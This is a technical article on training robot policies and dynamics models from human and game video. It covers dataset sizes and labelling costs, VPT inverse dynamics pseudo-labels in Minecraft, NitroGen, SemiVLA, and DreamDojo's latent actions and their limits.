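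NVIDIA released 100,000 hours of a collection called Human-1M in November 2026 and kept the other 900,000 hours. The collection pairs first-person video with continuous head and hand tracking, according to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O’Shei, 2026).

Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* (2025) is about as large as the public part of Human-1M and consists of video of factory work. Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026* reports that it covers 14,228 workers in Southeast Asia. Build AI supplies the lens parameters of each worker's camera, which software needs to convert pixels into angles, but no hand poses, so the videos have no action labels until someone runs tracking software on them.

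| Collection | Hours | Hand movements | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoDex | 829 | Tracked by a headset during recording | |
| World In Your Hands | over 1,000 | Tracked by a wearable kit | Depth |
| EgoVerse | 1,362 | Estimated from cameras | Head movement, task descriptions |
| Xperience-10M | 10,000 | Motion capture | Body movement, depth, sound |
| Egocentric-100K | about 100,000 | None listed | Lens parameters |
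| Human-1M (public part) | 100,000 | Tracked | Head movement, descriptions |
| HumanNet | 1,000,000 | Estimated from web video | Body movement, captions |

More detailed labels are also scarcer within a single collection. The simulation company Lightwheel has released 100,000 hours of first-person video (Paxton, 2026, *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel*). The company's *EgoSuite Open1K* page breaks down a separate release of 10,000 hours, of which 8,400 have only hand poses, 850 have hand and body poses, and just 50 have hand poses, body poses, wrist cameras and detailed descriptions.

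Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes an open recipe that lets researchers reproduce large-scale training on public data, using 50,000 hours of video labelled with hand movements and text. After further training on robot data, the model scored 92% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, when the test scenes were as tidy as the training scenes. It scored 69% in randomly altered scenes, so it was still sensitive to changes in its surroundings despite the varied human video.

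### The price of an hour

Filming is cheap, but processing the footage costs much more. Rest of World reports that Gao Bo, a stay-at-home mother in her 50s, earns 20 yuan (about $3) an hour for recording her chores six hours a day. An unnamed industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) said that capture costs about 100 yuan an hour and preparing the footage for robot training costs 500 to 700. Processing therefore accounts for more than 80% of the total of 600 to 800 yuan (about $90 to $120).

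The processing Yuan describes includes labelling the hands, describing the actions in words, sorting the video by content and having people check the results. Time spent scrolling on a phone does not count as useful footage. Maxinsights' figures roughly fit the expert's estimate. The company had about 200,000 hours at the start of 2026 and nearly 2 million by November, and it forecasts annual revenue of about $250 million, or some $140 for each new hour. This is only a rough check because a supplier may sell the same recording more than once, although EconoTimes reports that customers who order tailored footage may insist on exclusive rights.

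At $90 to $120 an hour, a collection the size of EgoScale's would cost about $1.9 million to $2.5 million. At the $200 to $1,000 an hour estimated for the data-collection centres, operators' wages for the same number of teleoperated hours would cost $4 million to $21 million.

Human video compares less favourably if an hour of it teaches a robot less than an hour of teleoperation does. Deng and Zhou tested this by pretraining one model on 1,000 hours of first-person video and another on 100 hours of robot data, then training both on the same 34 hours of robot data. The model pretrained on human video predicted robot actions equally well or slightly better. By that measure, ten hours of human video replace one hour of robot data. At the expert's prices, those ten hours would cost $900 to $1,200, which is at or above the estimated wages for an hour of teleoperation, though teleoperation also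 requires paying for robots and floor space. Web video with automatic labels, which Deng and Zhou have in mind, would be much cheaper. However, they measured only prediction error and did not run the models on a robot.

Low prices also depend on who is filmed and on what terms. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in a textile factory in southern India, wore a camera at work and learned from a reporter that the footage was for training robots. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) reports that she earns $90 a month for working six days a week, or about 40 cents an hour. Demand continues to grow. Shao (2026) reports in *In the Race for Robot Training Data* that the start-up Memories.ai has launched a platform that pays gig workers to film themselves, and that its customers include three leading AI companies.

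### How much of the hand a label must describe

Since labels account for most of the cost, it matters how detailed they need to be. EgoScale's researchers pretrained the model with three kinds of label and compared the resulting robots:

- Wrist movement alone did badly on every task. The robot often gripped tools too weakly or at an unstable height, or closed its hand too early.
- Wrist and fingertip positions helped on some tasks but gave inconsistent results. A separate network had to convert them into joint commands, and small errors in a fingertip's position often produced implausible hand postures, which made the robot lose its grip.
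- Wrist movement with the 22 retargeted joint angles worked most consistently.

This is good evidence that finger movements matter for tasks such as separating cards, but weaker evidence that joint angles are the best label in general, because the 22 angles are the commands for the hand used in the tests. The researchers also tested the pretrained model on a different robot, a Unitree G1 whose three-fingered hands have seven joints each. They added G1 recordings to the matched data and used small networks to translate between the two hands. On two tasks, putting a pen in a bin and dishes in a rack, human pretraining raised the success rate by more than 30 percentage points. The pretraining therefore carried over to a simpler hand, although it again needed recordings from the robot itself.

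### Force, touch and the limits of the robot

The joint angles in a label hardly differ between a loose grip and a firm one. According to O’Shei, video of human hands leaves out joint torques, the sense of touch and the limits of the robot's motors. Retargeting deals with only a small part of this. EgoScale's program keeps every joint within its range of movement, but it does not check whether the motors could produce the speed or force that the person used.

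The missing force is also a problem for learning cause and effect. Two people may make the same recorded hand movement, but one lifts a cup and the other lets it slip. A dynamics model will treat the difference as chance, as with the television's unrecorded button presses, and more video will not fix this.

The best reply to this objection is the result with four hours of robot data. Human video can show the robot how a person unscrews a cap, and a small amount of robot data can show which commands produce such movements on a particular robot hand. The gap between commanded and measured positions in the robot recordings also gives some indirect information about force. Four hours is 0.02% of the length of the human video, so supplying the missing information may take little robot data.

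The reply is more convincing for shirts than for bottles, because folding cloth needs little control of force. The bottle task needs a firm grip, and the policy succeeded 55% of the time. Typical failures included losing a stable hold after the cap came off. The policy could judge its grip only by sight, through the robot's three cameras. In every successful test, the robot also had at least one demonstration on its own body. Dyna reports that its scores on 39 tasks improved with more human video even before the model had seen any robot data. This would be stronger evidence against the need for alignment, but scores can improve without the model succeeding reliably.

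Punamiya and colleagues provide independent evidence that alignment matters. In tests at several laboratories, they trained policies on robot demonstrations together with human recordings. Neither eight hours of varied human data nor human data recorded in the same settings as the robot's brought a significant gain without the other. With two hours of the matched recordings, the policy benefited from the varied data, and the benefit grew as the varied data increased to eight hours.

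Human data improved the scores on most tasks by up to 30%, but one of the three robots got worse at bagging groceries. Its arms are mounted at the sides of a frame, and the researchers suspect that this forced its operators to use different movements from those in the human videos. Better hand tracking would not close this embodiment gap, the difference between the recorded human's body and the robot's. Karcini's group argues that in such cases the robot needs to reproduce the effect of a movement in its own way.

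Other researchers are trying to record touch directly. *EgoExplorer* (Zhang, 2026) presents 100 hours of people at work, mostly in professional jobs, with video, whole-body and finger movements, and touch readings. That is about half a percent of EgoScale's total, and the tests of transferring movements to a humanoid robot were preliminary and simulated. No one has yet shown how much touch data a robot would need, or whether a few hours could serve as an anchor, as four hours of robot data did.

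### Predicting what a hand movement will do

EgoScale's model is a policy, but the same kind of label can also train a dynamics model. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduce each hand to its wrist pose and one number for how closed it is, which a simple gripper can copy. From human video they train a policy, a dynamics model and a third model that estimates how close a scene is to success. The dynamics model predicts the 3D motion of points in the scene and a summary of the scene's appearance.

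When the robot fails, the policy proposes several corrections from the point of failure. The dynamics model predicts the result of each, the third model ranks them, and the best ones become training examples for an improved policy. This lets the robot compare actions that nobody took in the recording. The method raised the average success rate from 40% to 81% on seven tasks, across a mobile robot and a fixed arm. The researchers first adapted the dynamics model to the robots' own successes and failures, so the gain does not show how well a model trained only on human video would have predicted the effects of a robot's actions.

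## Labelling video with a model trained on a few labels: VPT in Minecraft

EgoScale's labels come from software that measures where a hand is. Another approach is to record the true actions for a small amount of video, train a model to guess the action from what changes on screen, and use it to label a much larger amount. Researchers call the guessed labels pseudo-labels, or pseudo-actions when they stand for robot commands. In the clearest example, from 2022, OpenAI trained such a model on fewer than 2,000 hours of recorded play and used it to label 70,000 hours of web video of Minecraft, a game in which players dig up blocks and build with them.

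### From paid players to a policy

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, describe these steps:

1. Paid players installed a modified copy of the game that recorded the screen, the keys and the mouse 20 times a second. They mostly played as they normally would.
2. The researchers used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, which guesses an action from the observations before and after it. It reads 128 frames (6.4 seconds) at once. The researchers kept only its guesses for the middle 64 frames, so that it nearly always had at least 1.6 seconds of video on either side.
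3. They found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video on the web and kept about 70,000. A filter, trained on 8,800 images that crowd workers had sorted, removed clips with logos, webcam pictures or other versions of the game. The inverse dynamics model then labelled the rest.
4. They trained a policy on the labelled web video by behavioural cloning.

The two models differ in what they see. For a clip of T frames, they estimate:

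inverse dynamics model: p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T)

policy: p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

The policy receives no frames after the current frame t, because it has to choose an action before the result exists. On recordings not used in training, the inverse dynamics model correctly predicted 90.6% of key presses, and its predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movements.

### How far each labelled hour went

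The model labelled about 36 hours of web video for each hour of labelled play it was trained on (70,000 / 1,962). At $20 an hour, the labelled play cost about $40,000, or 57 cents for each hour of web video. Paying people to play for 70,000 hours would have cost $1.4 million.

Baker and colleagues think 100 hours of labelled play, costing $2,000, would have been enough for most of their results, which would make the ratio of video to labelled play 700 to 1. They tested this on a smaller scale by training inverse dynamics models on different amounts of labelled play, using each one to label about 3,000 hours of video from the beginnings of games, and training a policy on each set of labels. More labelled play led to policies that were better at making things, but only up to about 100 hours. The ratio they tested was therefore 30 to 1. The 700 to 1 figure assumes that a model good enough to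 label the first minutes of a game is also good enough to label the rest.

Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* applies the method to ordinary computer use.

| Project | Labelled hours | Unlabelled hours | Unlabelled hours per labelled hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 1,962 | 70,000 | 36 |
| VPT, test with early-game video | 100 | 3,000 | 30 |
| Standard Intelligence | 40,000 | 11,000,000 | 275 |

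Standard Intelligence compared training on guessed labels with training on contractors' recordings. The guessed labels gave better results on tasks that mainly need a mouse, but the model learned typing more slowly from them. The company attributes this to errors in the labels.

### What the Minecraft policy could do

Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. A player with a one-half chance of attacking at each step would manage this about once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so learning the game by trial and error alone is nearly hopeless. The policy trained on web video chopped down trees and turned the logs into planks without further training. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, far fewer than the paid players' 5.44.

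The model learned to make stone tools after further training on about 420 hours of play in which paid players built houses. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a smaller version on video of early play and then by trial and error, with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. In ten-minute games, it made an iron pickaxe more than 80% of the time, found diamonds almost 20% of the time and made the diamond pickaxe 2.5% of the time. The figures for human players with the same goal were 57%, 15% and 12%. A model trained by trial and error without first learning from video earned almost no reward.

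These results show that imperfect labels can teach useful behaviour, but, like the tests at Generalist and Xiaomi, they don't measure whether the policy can predict consequences.

### Why naming an action is easier than choosing one

Baker and colleagues found that the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much labelled data as a policy to reach the same accuracy. Morin, Byeon and colleagues explain this with mazes in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026). An agent that was at position (3, 5) and is now at (4, 5) must have moved right. An inverse dynamics model needs only four such rules, one for each direction, and they work in every maze. A policy must know the route to the exit, which is harder to learn in larger mazes and changes whenever the exit moves.

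Chance also makes choosing harder. Suppose an agent has to cross an open grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, so that going right and going down are equally good. If it tosses a coin at each step, even a perfect policy can predict only half of its moves (except at the edges of the grid), but two successive positions reveal each one. In the language of information theory, the uncertainty about the action is one bit before the move and zero after it. Seeing the next observation can never increase this uncertainty on average:

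H(a | o, o′) ≤ H(a | o)

Morin and colleagues tested the method on 16 simple video games. Using guessed labels produced much better policies than using the labelled data alone in nine of them, and little or no gain in the other seven. The gains were generally larger in games where a character moves only when the player moves it, and smaller where momentum, gravity or moving platforms also move it. In those games, a change of position is not enough to identify which key was pressed.

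### When the guess fails

Different actions can look the same on video. A Minecraft player who presses forward and back together stays in place, just like one who presses neither. Copying text on a computer changes nothing on screen until the user pastes it. Standard Intelligence deals with this by letting its model examine minutes of video, which helps only if the user later pastes the text. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* describes the output of a similar model as the inputs "visually implied by the frames", which fairly describes what any such model can recover.

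An inverse dynamics model can also be too sensitive to small visual differences. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training* (2025), a Minecraft inverse dynamics model could reliably tell walking from sprinting, although the two look nearly alike. But when researchers retouched only the cracks in a tree trunk, the model predicted the wrong action. A model this sensitive may struggle with video whose graphics differ from its training data.

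An unfamiliar game or body is a larger obstacle. OpenAI's model could label only Minecraft. *D2E* (2025) presents a model that can also guess actions in games it was not trained on, and open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B* lists the model's training data as 267 hours from 29 PC games. All of those games use a keyboard and mouse, but two robot arms may have no commands in common.

The images also hide forces such as grip strength, as video of human hands does. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) adds that errors accumulate in unusual situations, where a dynamics model most needs reliable labels.

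### How wrong labels distort a dynamics model

OpenAI trained a policy on the labels its model guessed, but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that such labels can also train a dynamics model. A wrong label teaches a policy to copy the wrong action, whereas it teaches a dynamics model to credit an action with an effect that something else caused.

The faulty television from earlier shows how this happens. It changes channel with probability 0.75 after a press and 0.25 without one, and the viewer presses in half of the minutes. Even a perfect inverse dynamics model can't be sure whether the viewer pressed, because a press is 75% likely after a change of channel and 25% likely after no change. The table shows what a dynamics model would learn from labels made in different ways.

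| Source of the labels | Chance of a change after a "press" | Chance of a change without one | Apparent effect of a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the real presses | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Log with one label in ten wrong at random | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| The likeliest action every time | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| An action drawn with the model's probabilities | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The same, for new viewers who press in 90% of minutes | 0.875 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

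Random labelling errors make the button's effect look weaker than it is. Always choosing the most likely action makes the effect look perfectly reliable, because the model labels every change as a press. A quarter of those labels are wrong, yet a dynamics model would fit them without error, and testing it on more labels of the same kind would not reveal the mistakes.

Drawing each label at random according to the model's probabilities, as OpenAI did, avoids this problem. But those probabilities depend on how often the viewers in the labelled recordings pressed the button, so if people in the new video press more often, the labels are wrong again, as in the last row. Web video adds new scenes, but the inverse dynamics model's assumptions limit what can be learned from it about the effect of a press.

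In Minecraft the damage is probably small, because most key presses have a fixed and visible effect. Physical contact is less predictable, and some attempts have no visible effect. If a robot pushes a heavy box that doesn't move, the most likely guess from the images may be that the robot did nothing. A dynamics model trained on such labels would not learn that heavy boxes resist a push.

As at the data-collection centres, cleaning data to help a policy can remove evidence that a dynamics model needs. Players do nothing in 35% of frames, but early versions of OpenAI's policy were often idle more than 95% of the time, so the researchers deleted idle frames, which show what happens without an action.

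### Reading the controller: NitroGen

Some players put a small picture of a controller in the corner of their videos, with buttons that light up when they press them. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, used these pictures to label video with the players' actions. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. Software finds the controller by comparing frames with about 300 templates, and a model then reads the buttons and joysticks.

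The researchers made 8 million labelled training examples for the second model by pasting controllers with random button positions onto game frames, so nobody had to label them by hand. On their own recordings of six games, the system read buttons correctly 96% of the time, and its readings accounted for 84% of the variation in joystick positions.

For learning cause and effect, these labels have an advantage over guesses from an inverse dynamics model because they record the button press itself, even when the press does nothing. But the overlay can lag slightly, so a character may start to jump before the recorded press. Players also change their controller settings, so the same button can do different things in two videos.

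The researchers kept only segments in which the player was active at least half the time, which left 40,000 hours, and hid the controller shown in the video so that the policy couldn't read the actions from it. They then tested the pretrained policy on a 3D action role-playing game that they had left out of its training. With 30 hours of data from that game, it did 52% better at combat and 25% better at navigation than a policy trained from scratch, but only 5% better on tasks specific to the game. General skills transferred well, but the policy still had to learn the new game's rules from that game's data.

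### From a known keyboard to a robot

Every Minecraft player controls the same body with the same set of actions, so a model trained on labels from a few players can label everyone's videos. If a model trained on DROID's 350 labelled hours could label as much video per hour of training data as OpenAI's did, it would label about 12,500 hours of video of the same robot arm. The web has plenty of video of people but probably very little of that arm.

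Guessed labels are also easier to check in a game than on a robot, because a researcher can replay the inputs from the same starting point and compare the pictures. The check only works for short stretches, though. When Magne and colleagues replayed exact recordings of human inputs, the pictures visibly diverged from the originals after about one minute in games with continuous controls and three minutes in games with buttons only. To replay a robot's actions, someone would have to put every object back, and friction might still differ.

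The most controlled robot test comes from He, Liu and Sanchez (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Vision-Language-Action Model*. Their method, SemiVLA, starts from an existing policy and recordings of which only 10% have action labels. A "teacher" copy of the policy guesses the missing actions, and a "student" copy learns from them. The teacher doesn't see the next frame, so it faces the harder problem of choosing an action rather than naming one. To compensate, the method gives each guess three scores:

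- whether the image contains what the instruction refers to;
- whether the movement is smooth and within normal limits;
- whether a small dynamics model, given the guessed action, predicts the next image correctly.

The method multiplies the scores, so one low score is enough to reject a guess. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.32. The method accepted 36.8% of guesses.

On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the policy succeeded 81.0% of the time when trained on the labelled tenth alone, 87.9% with SemiVLA, and 88.1% with every label. He and colleagues highlight a higher figure, 89.0%, but that version also changed which parts of the policy they trained. Accepting guesses based on the teacher's confidence alone gave 83.2%, so most of the gain came from stricter checks and more careful updates to the teacher.

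All of this took place in simulation, with unlabelled recordings from the same benchmark. The checks also have weaknesses when the goal is to learn cause and effect. The method trains the small dynamics model on guesses it has already accepted, so a consistent mistake could pass the check. The smoothness score penalises sudden movements, which are common when something slips or collides.

Other researchers try to make new video resemble the video their labelling model was trained on. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) describes turning a video of a person into one of a robot, then labelling it with an inverse dynamics model trained on teleoperated recordings. The model's wrist positions were less accurate than those from hand tracking, so the method uses tracking for the wrist and the model's predictions for the fingers. *RynnWorld-Latent*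 (2026) describes converting human movements directly into robot commands. The method treats the results as pseudo-labels rather than true commands and filters them before training a policy.

The video itself can also be generated. *VeriTouch* (2026) summarises DreamGen, a system that generates videos of a robot at work and recovers pseudo-actions from them. *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (2026) explains that an inverse dynamics model finds an action that could account for a change. The model may output one even when the generated change is physically impossible. A dynamics model trained on these videos and labels would learn the video generator's mistakes as physics. VeriTouch screens the generated images and touch readings before it labels them, which can catch implausible contacts but can't measure what a real robot would have felt.

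According to *Pixels to Play* (2025), most robotics papers on learning from unlabelled video describe methods that first infer codes for the actions, then connect those codes to motor commands.

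## Inferring actions with no labels: DreamDojo

A model can learn its own short code for the change between two frames without any action labels. Researchers call this code a latent action. The model that labelled the Minecraft videos, by contrast, first had to learn from recorded play what each key press looks like on screen. In February 2026, NVIDIA published DreamDojo, a dynamics model pretrained on 44,711 hours of first-person human video with latent actions in place of real ones.

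### How a model makes up its own labels

Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamDojo*, train two networks together:

1. The encoder receives two successive frames and reduces them to 32 numbers, the latent action.
2. The decoder receives the first frame and the 32 numbers, but not the second frame.
3. The decoder rebuilds the second frame, and training adjusts both networks to bring the result closer to the real one.

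Suppose a hand and a cup both move 2 cm to the left between the two frames. The first frame already gives the decoder the table, the lighting and the pattern on the cup. Only the movement is missing, so that is the most useful thing for the code to contain.

Training minimises this loss, where o and o′ are the two frames and z is the latent action:

L = −E[log p(o′ | o, z)] + β × KL(q(z | o, o′) ‖ N(0, 1))

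The first term is large when the decoder rebuilds the second frame badly. The second is a charge for information. For each of the 32 numbers, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the model draws the number at random around that mean. The KL term measures how far this differs from standard random noise, and for one number it equals:

½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the number is pure noise and its KL penalty is zero. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, it carries a fairly precise value and the penalty is 2.3 nats, or about 3.3 bits. At that precision, all 32 numbers together would carry about 107 bits, while one uncompressed frame at the encoder's resolution takes 1.8 million bits.

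Researchers call this limit an information bottleneck. Without it, the encoder could put the whole second frame into the code for the decoder to copy, and the code would describe a picture instead of a change. If the bottleneck is too tight, the code loses small finger movements. The constant β sets how heavily training penalizes information in the code.

The code represents the change, not its cause. In the television example, an encoder would learn one code for "the channel changed" and another for "the channel stayed the same", whether or not anyone had pressed the button.

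### From Genie's eight codes to continuous ones

*Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) traces latent action models back to work from 2019. The best-known early example is Google DeepMind's Genie (2024). Its developers trained it on about 30,000 hours of web video of two-dimensional platform games and allowed only eight codes. The videos came with no record of key presses, yet a player could start from a still picture, pick a code at each step and watch the scene respond. Players had to try the codes to find out which one made the character jump.

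Eight codes suit a game with a few buttons, but human hands and ordinary scenes change in many more ways. Garrido and colleagues, mostly at Meta, compared three kinds of bottleneck on varied web video. The first was a fixed set of codes, as in Genie, and the second added noise to continuous codes, as in DreamDojo. The third used a penalty that pushes most of the numbers in the code towards zero. With the fixed set, the model predicted the next moment hardly better than one with no latent action. It also failed to reproduce a man walking into the picture, which models with the other two bottlenecks could do.

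### How DreamDojo uses the codes

NVIDIA crowdsourced most of DreamDojo's video, 43,827 hours, in homes, shops, schools and workplaces. Another 829 hours come from EgoDex, the headset recordings that EgoScale also used, and 55 hours come from NVIDIA's laboratory, where people wore gloves that tracked their hands.

Gao and colleagues report that the collection has 2,000 times as many scenes as the most diverse public robot datasets, counting each of its 1.1 million clips as a separate scene. They also count more than 9,869 unique scenes, about 17 times DROID's 564. EgoScale reports the same figure of 9,869, so the two NVIDIA collections probably overlap.

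Once the encoder has labelled all the video, a much larger model learns to predict the next frames from one frame and the latent actions. NVIDIA built this model from Cosmos-Predict2.5, its existing video generator. In post-training, the researchers reset the layer that receives the actions and train the whole model on recordings of a particular robot with its true actions. The finished robot model therefore doesn't use the latent actions, which only help it learn about actions and their effects before it sees the robot's.

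EgoScale, also from NVIDIA, labelled similar video with hand-tracking software. Gao and colleagues chose latent actions instead because trackers leave out arm movements and walking, struggle when hands are hidden, and describe the human hand in detail that may not suit a very different robot.

### What the made-up labels are worth

To test this choice, the researchers pretrained versions of the model in different ways, then trained them all on the same labelled recordings of a GR-1, a humanoid robot made by Fourier. They compared the models' predictions with real footage of the robot handling objects that did not appear in those recordings.

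The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios, which measure how closely a predicted picture matches the real one:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(M² / MSE)

M is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. The unit is the decibel, and each extra decibel means the MSE is about 21% lower.

| Pretraining | Score on test clips based on the laboratory video | Score on test clips based on EgoDex |
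|---|---|---|
| None on human video | 20.58 | 19.95 |
| Video without actions | 20.80 | 19.92 |
| Video with latent actions | 20.91 | 20.34 |
| Video with tracked hand movements | 20.96 | 20.47 |

Latent actions achieved 88% of the gain that tracked hands did on the first set of clips and 75% on the second. Video without actions achieved a little over half of the gain on the first set and none on the second. Even tracked hands lowered the squared error by only about 10%. The comparison covers only the 55 and 829 hours for which tracked hands exist, so it does not show how latent actions would compare with good tracking across the whole collection.

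Gao and colleagues conclude that naive training on passive video "overlooks the causality between video observations and actions". Video without actions did teach the model something about how unfamiliar objects behave. But a model trained that way has to predict both what the hand will do and what will happen to the cup, and it never learns that the hand's movement causes what happens to the cup. With a latent action as input, it can learn to predict the result of a given movement.

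### Unusual actions and more data

In another test, the researchers had the robot do things that demonstrations rarely contain, such as patting a toy or reaching for an object and missing it. They call these counterfactual actions. The robot really performed them, so the researchers could check the predictions against footage, but the test does not compare two different actions from the same starting point.

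The next table shows how the scores changed as the researchers added human video. The middle column covers test clips modelled on the crowdsourced collection.

| Human video in pretraining | Hours | Score on clips based on the crowdsourced video | Score on unusual actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.27 | 20.47 |
| Laboratory video | 55 | 18.62 | 20.76 |
| Laboratory video and EgoDex | 884 | 18.71 | 20.80 |
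| All three collections | 44,711 | 18.72 | 20.85 |

Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that more diverse data improve the model's control over actions. The scores rise at every step, but the first 55 hours account for three quarters of the gain on unusual actions, and the other 44,656 hours added only 0.1 decibels. One reason may be that every version was pretrained for the same 50,000 steps and drew equally on each collection, so the largest collection supplied only a third of the examples. The two final models trained for longer and drew mostly on the crowdsourced video. The smaller scored 20.91, and the larger, with seven times as many parameters, scored 21.09.

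In an earlier design, every predicted frame received the whole sequence of actions, including future ones. Gao and colleagues instead gave each group of four frames only its own four actions. This raised the score on unusual actions by 1.3 decibels, more than three times the gain from all the human video. In that comparison, a version trained without human video scored 20.98 decibels after 30,000 steps on robot data, slightly above the smaller final DreamDojo model. The two experiments may differ in other settings, but the result suggests that human video affects this test no more than ordinary training choices do.

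Human judges saw a clearer benefit. Twelve volunteers compared predictions for scenes with edited, unfamiliar backgrounds. They preferred the smaller DreamDojo to the model trained without human video in 62.5% of comparisons for realistic physics and 63.5% for following the robot's actions. For the larger DreamDojo, the figures were 73.5% and 72.6%.

The researchers also tested whether the predictions help in choosing actions. They post-trained DreamDojo on recordings of an AgiBot robot packing fruit, then ran several versions of a policy both on the real robot and inside the model. Success rates in the model rose and fell almost exactly with the real ones (a correlation of 0.995). In a planning test across ten real scenes, five versions of a policy each proposed an action, DreamDojo predicted the results, and a separate model picked the best action. This raised the success rate by 17% over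 the best single version.

However, success rates inside DreamDojo were often higher than in reality. Gao and colleagues say this is because the model has difficulty generating subtle failures. They say it also handles uncommon actions, such as slapping and fast waving, poorly. They suggest training on recordings of policies at work, which would include more mistakes.

### A code for whatever moves

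The main objection to latent actions is that the loss does not distinguish what the agent did from whatever else moved. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified linear version of the method and connects it to principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which they vary most.

Suppose, for example, that a robot's pushes change the picture with a variance of 1, while a curtain blowing in the background changes it with a variance of 4, independently of the pushes. If the code holds a single number, using it to describe the push leaves an average squared error of 4, because the decoder can't predict the curtain, while using it to describe the curtain leaves an error of 1. Training to reduce the error therefore leads the code to describe the curtain and omit the push. A code with two numbers can hold both,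 but a dynamics model then receives the curtain's movement as if it were part of the action.

Nikulin's group saw the same failure with moving video backgrounds. Labels for at most 2.5% of the recordings partly fixed the problem when the encoder used them early enough. The analysis by Zhang, Pearce and colleagues is compatible with this result. It supports adding a task in which the model predicts the true action, and cleaning the data, which in the example would mean leaving out videos with curtains.

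The code may also record the outcome of the action, because the encoder receives the second frame, in which the cup has already moved. A dynamics model can then predict where the cup goes by reading its movement from the code, without learning that the hand pushed it. When a robot's commands later replace the codes, the model no longer has that information, because a command describes only the robot.

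First-person video reduces the first problem. The camera moves with the person and the hands fill much of the picture, so the agent causes much of the change in it. Gao and colleagues report that their codes mainly capture human actions in such video. As evidence, they give examples in which people and robots making the same movement in different scenes have the most similar codes. These examples show that the codes contain the movement, but not how much else they contain. The robot results are more reassuring, because training with the codes improved predictions even after the robot's own actions replaced them.

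### Finding the action in the code

Several methods published in 2026 try to get more of the action, and less of everything else, into the code.

Garrido and colleagues used the least controlled material, YouTube videos of all kinds. They kept the bottleneck, but their model predicts a summary of the next frame, produced by a pretrained video encoder called V-JEPA 2, instead of the frame's pixels. They expect this to make the model less likely to encode background detail such as swaying leaves. The codes still cover whatever any person or object in the scene does. For example, the researchers could use the code for a person entering the frame in one video to make someone enter in another.

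Many of the codes represent "actions" that no agent could take, such as making a stranger walk in. Garrido and colleagues deal with this by training a small controller on labelled recordings to convert a robot's known actions into codes. The large model itself needs no labelled recordings. With the controller, it solved manipulation and navigation tasks about as well as models trained on labelled data from those tasks.

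In *OnlyAct*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) at the University of Oxford argue that the bottleneck is a poor tool, because tightening it loses detail and loosening it lets in information about the scene. They start with V-JEPA 2, which already responds to motion, and adjust it by comparing pairs of frames. They cut the moving part out of one pair, paste it into a different scene, and train the model to give the original and the copy similar codes. They also train it to give different codes to other moments of the same video, which share the scene but usually show a different movement.

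To measure how much the codes reveal about real actions, Li and colleagues trained a linear model to predict the true action from each code. On average over 12 datasets, OnlyAct's codes explained 49% of the variation in the actions, and codes from DreamDojo's method explained 21%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DreamDojo because they retrained its encoder on their own 168,000 pairs of frames, while training the original encoder drew about 100 million pairs.

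They also fed the codes to the same dynamics model, fine-tuned it with real actions and had it predict the next frame under each of several commands. This is the kind of substitution test Kim recommends. In Minecraft, a separate classifier recognised the command from the predicted frame 82% of the time with OnlyAct and 79% with DreamDojo's codes, compared with 90% for real frames. The gap between the two methods was largest for driving, where the correlation between commanded and predicted forward motion was 0.93 with OnlyAct and 0.72 with DreamDojo's codes. Each result comes from a single fine-tuning run.

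OnlyAct's cutting and pasting answers only part of the objection. It separates moving things from the scene behind them, but a passing car also moves, so the method would paste it into the new scene just as it would a hand. Pasting also works only with a fixed camera. For most head-camera video, the method changes the colours instead, which removes much less of the scene.

### When the same command has different effects

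*OneLA* (2026), from Alibaba and Tsinghua University, distinguishes a code inferred from video, which describes what happened, from a command, which describes what someone tried to do. A forward command produces no movement if a wall is in the way. A model that treats the two as the same may wrongly learn that pressing forward always moves the player.

The encoder trains on 1.8 million clips from games, driving, navigation, robots and everyday activities. Its loss combines DreamDojo's two terms with a penalty on the size of the numbers in the code, which favours codes that use few of the 32 numbers. It also requires each number to stand for a separate direction of change at a fixed scale, so that the model can't lower the penalty by shrinking the numbers and enlarging their effect.

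Small networks then translate key presses, steering and robot commands into codes. The dynamics model receives either the translated command or the inferred code, and has to predict both the picture and the code of the change that really occurred. Given a command to walk into a wall, it should therefore predict a code for standing still. People who inspected 50 generated videos found collisions in 18 without code prediction and in 11 with it. This difference could be due to chance.

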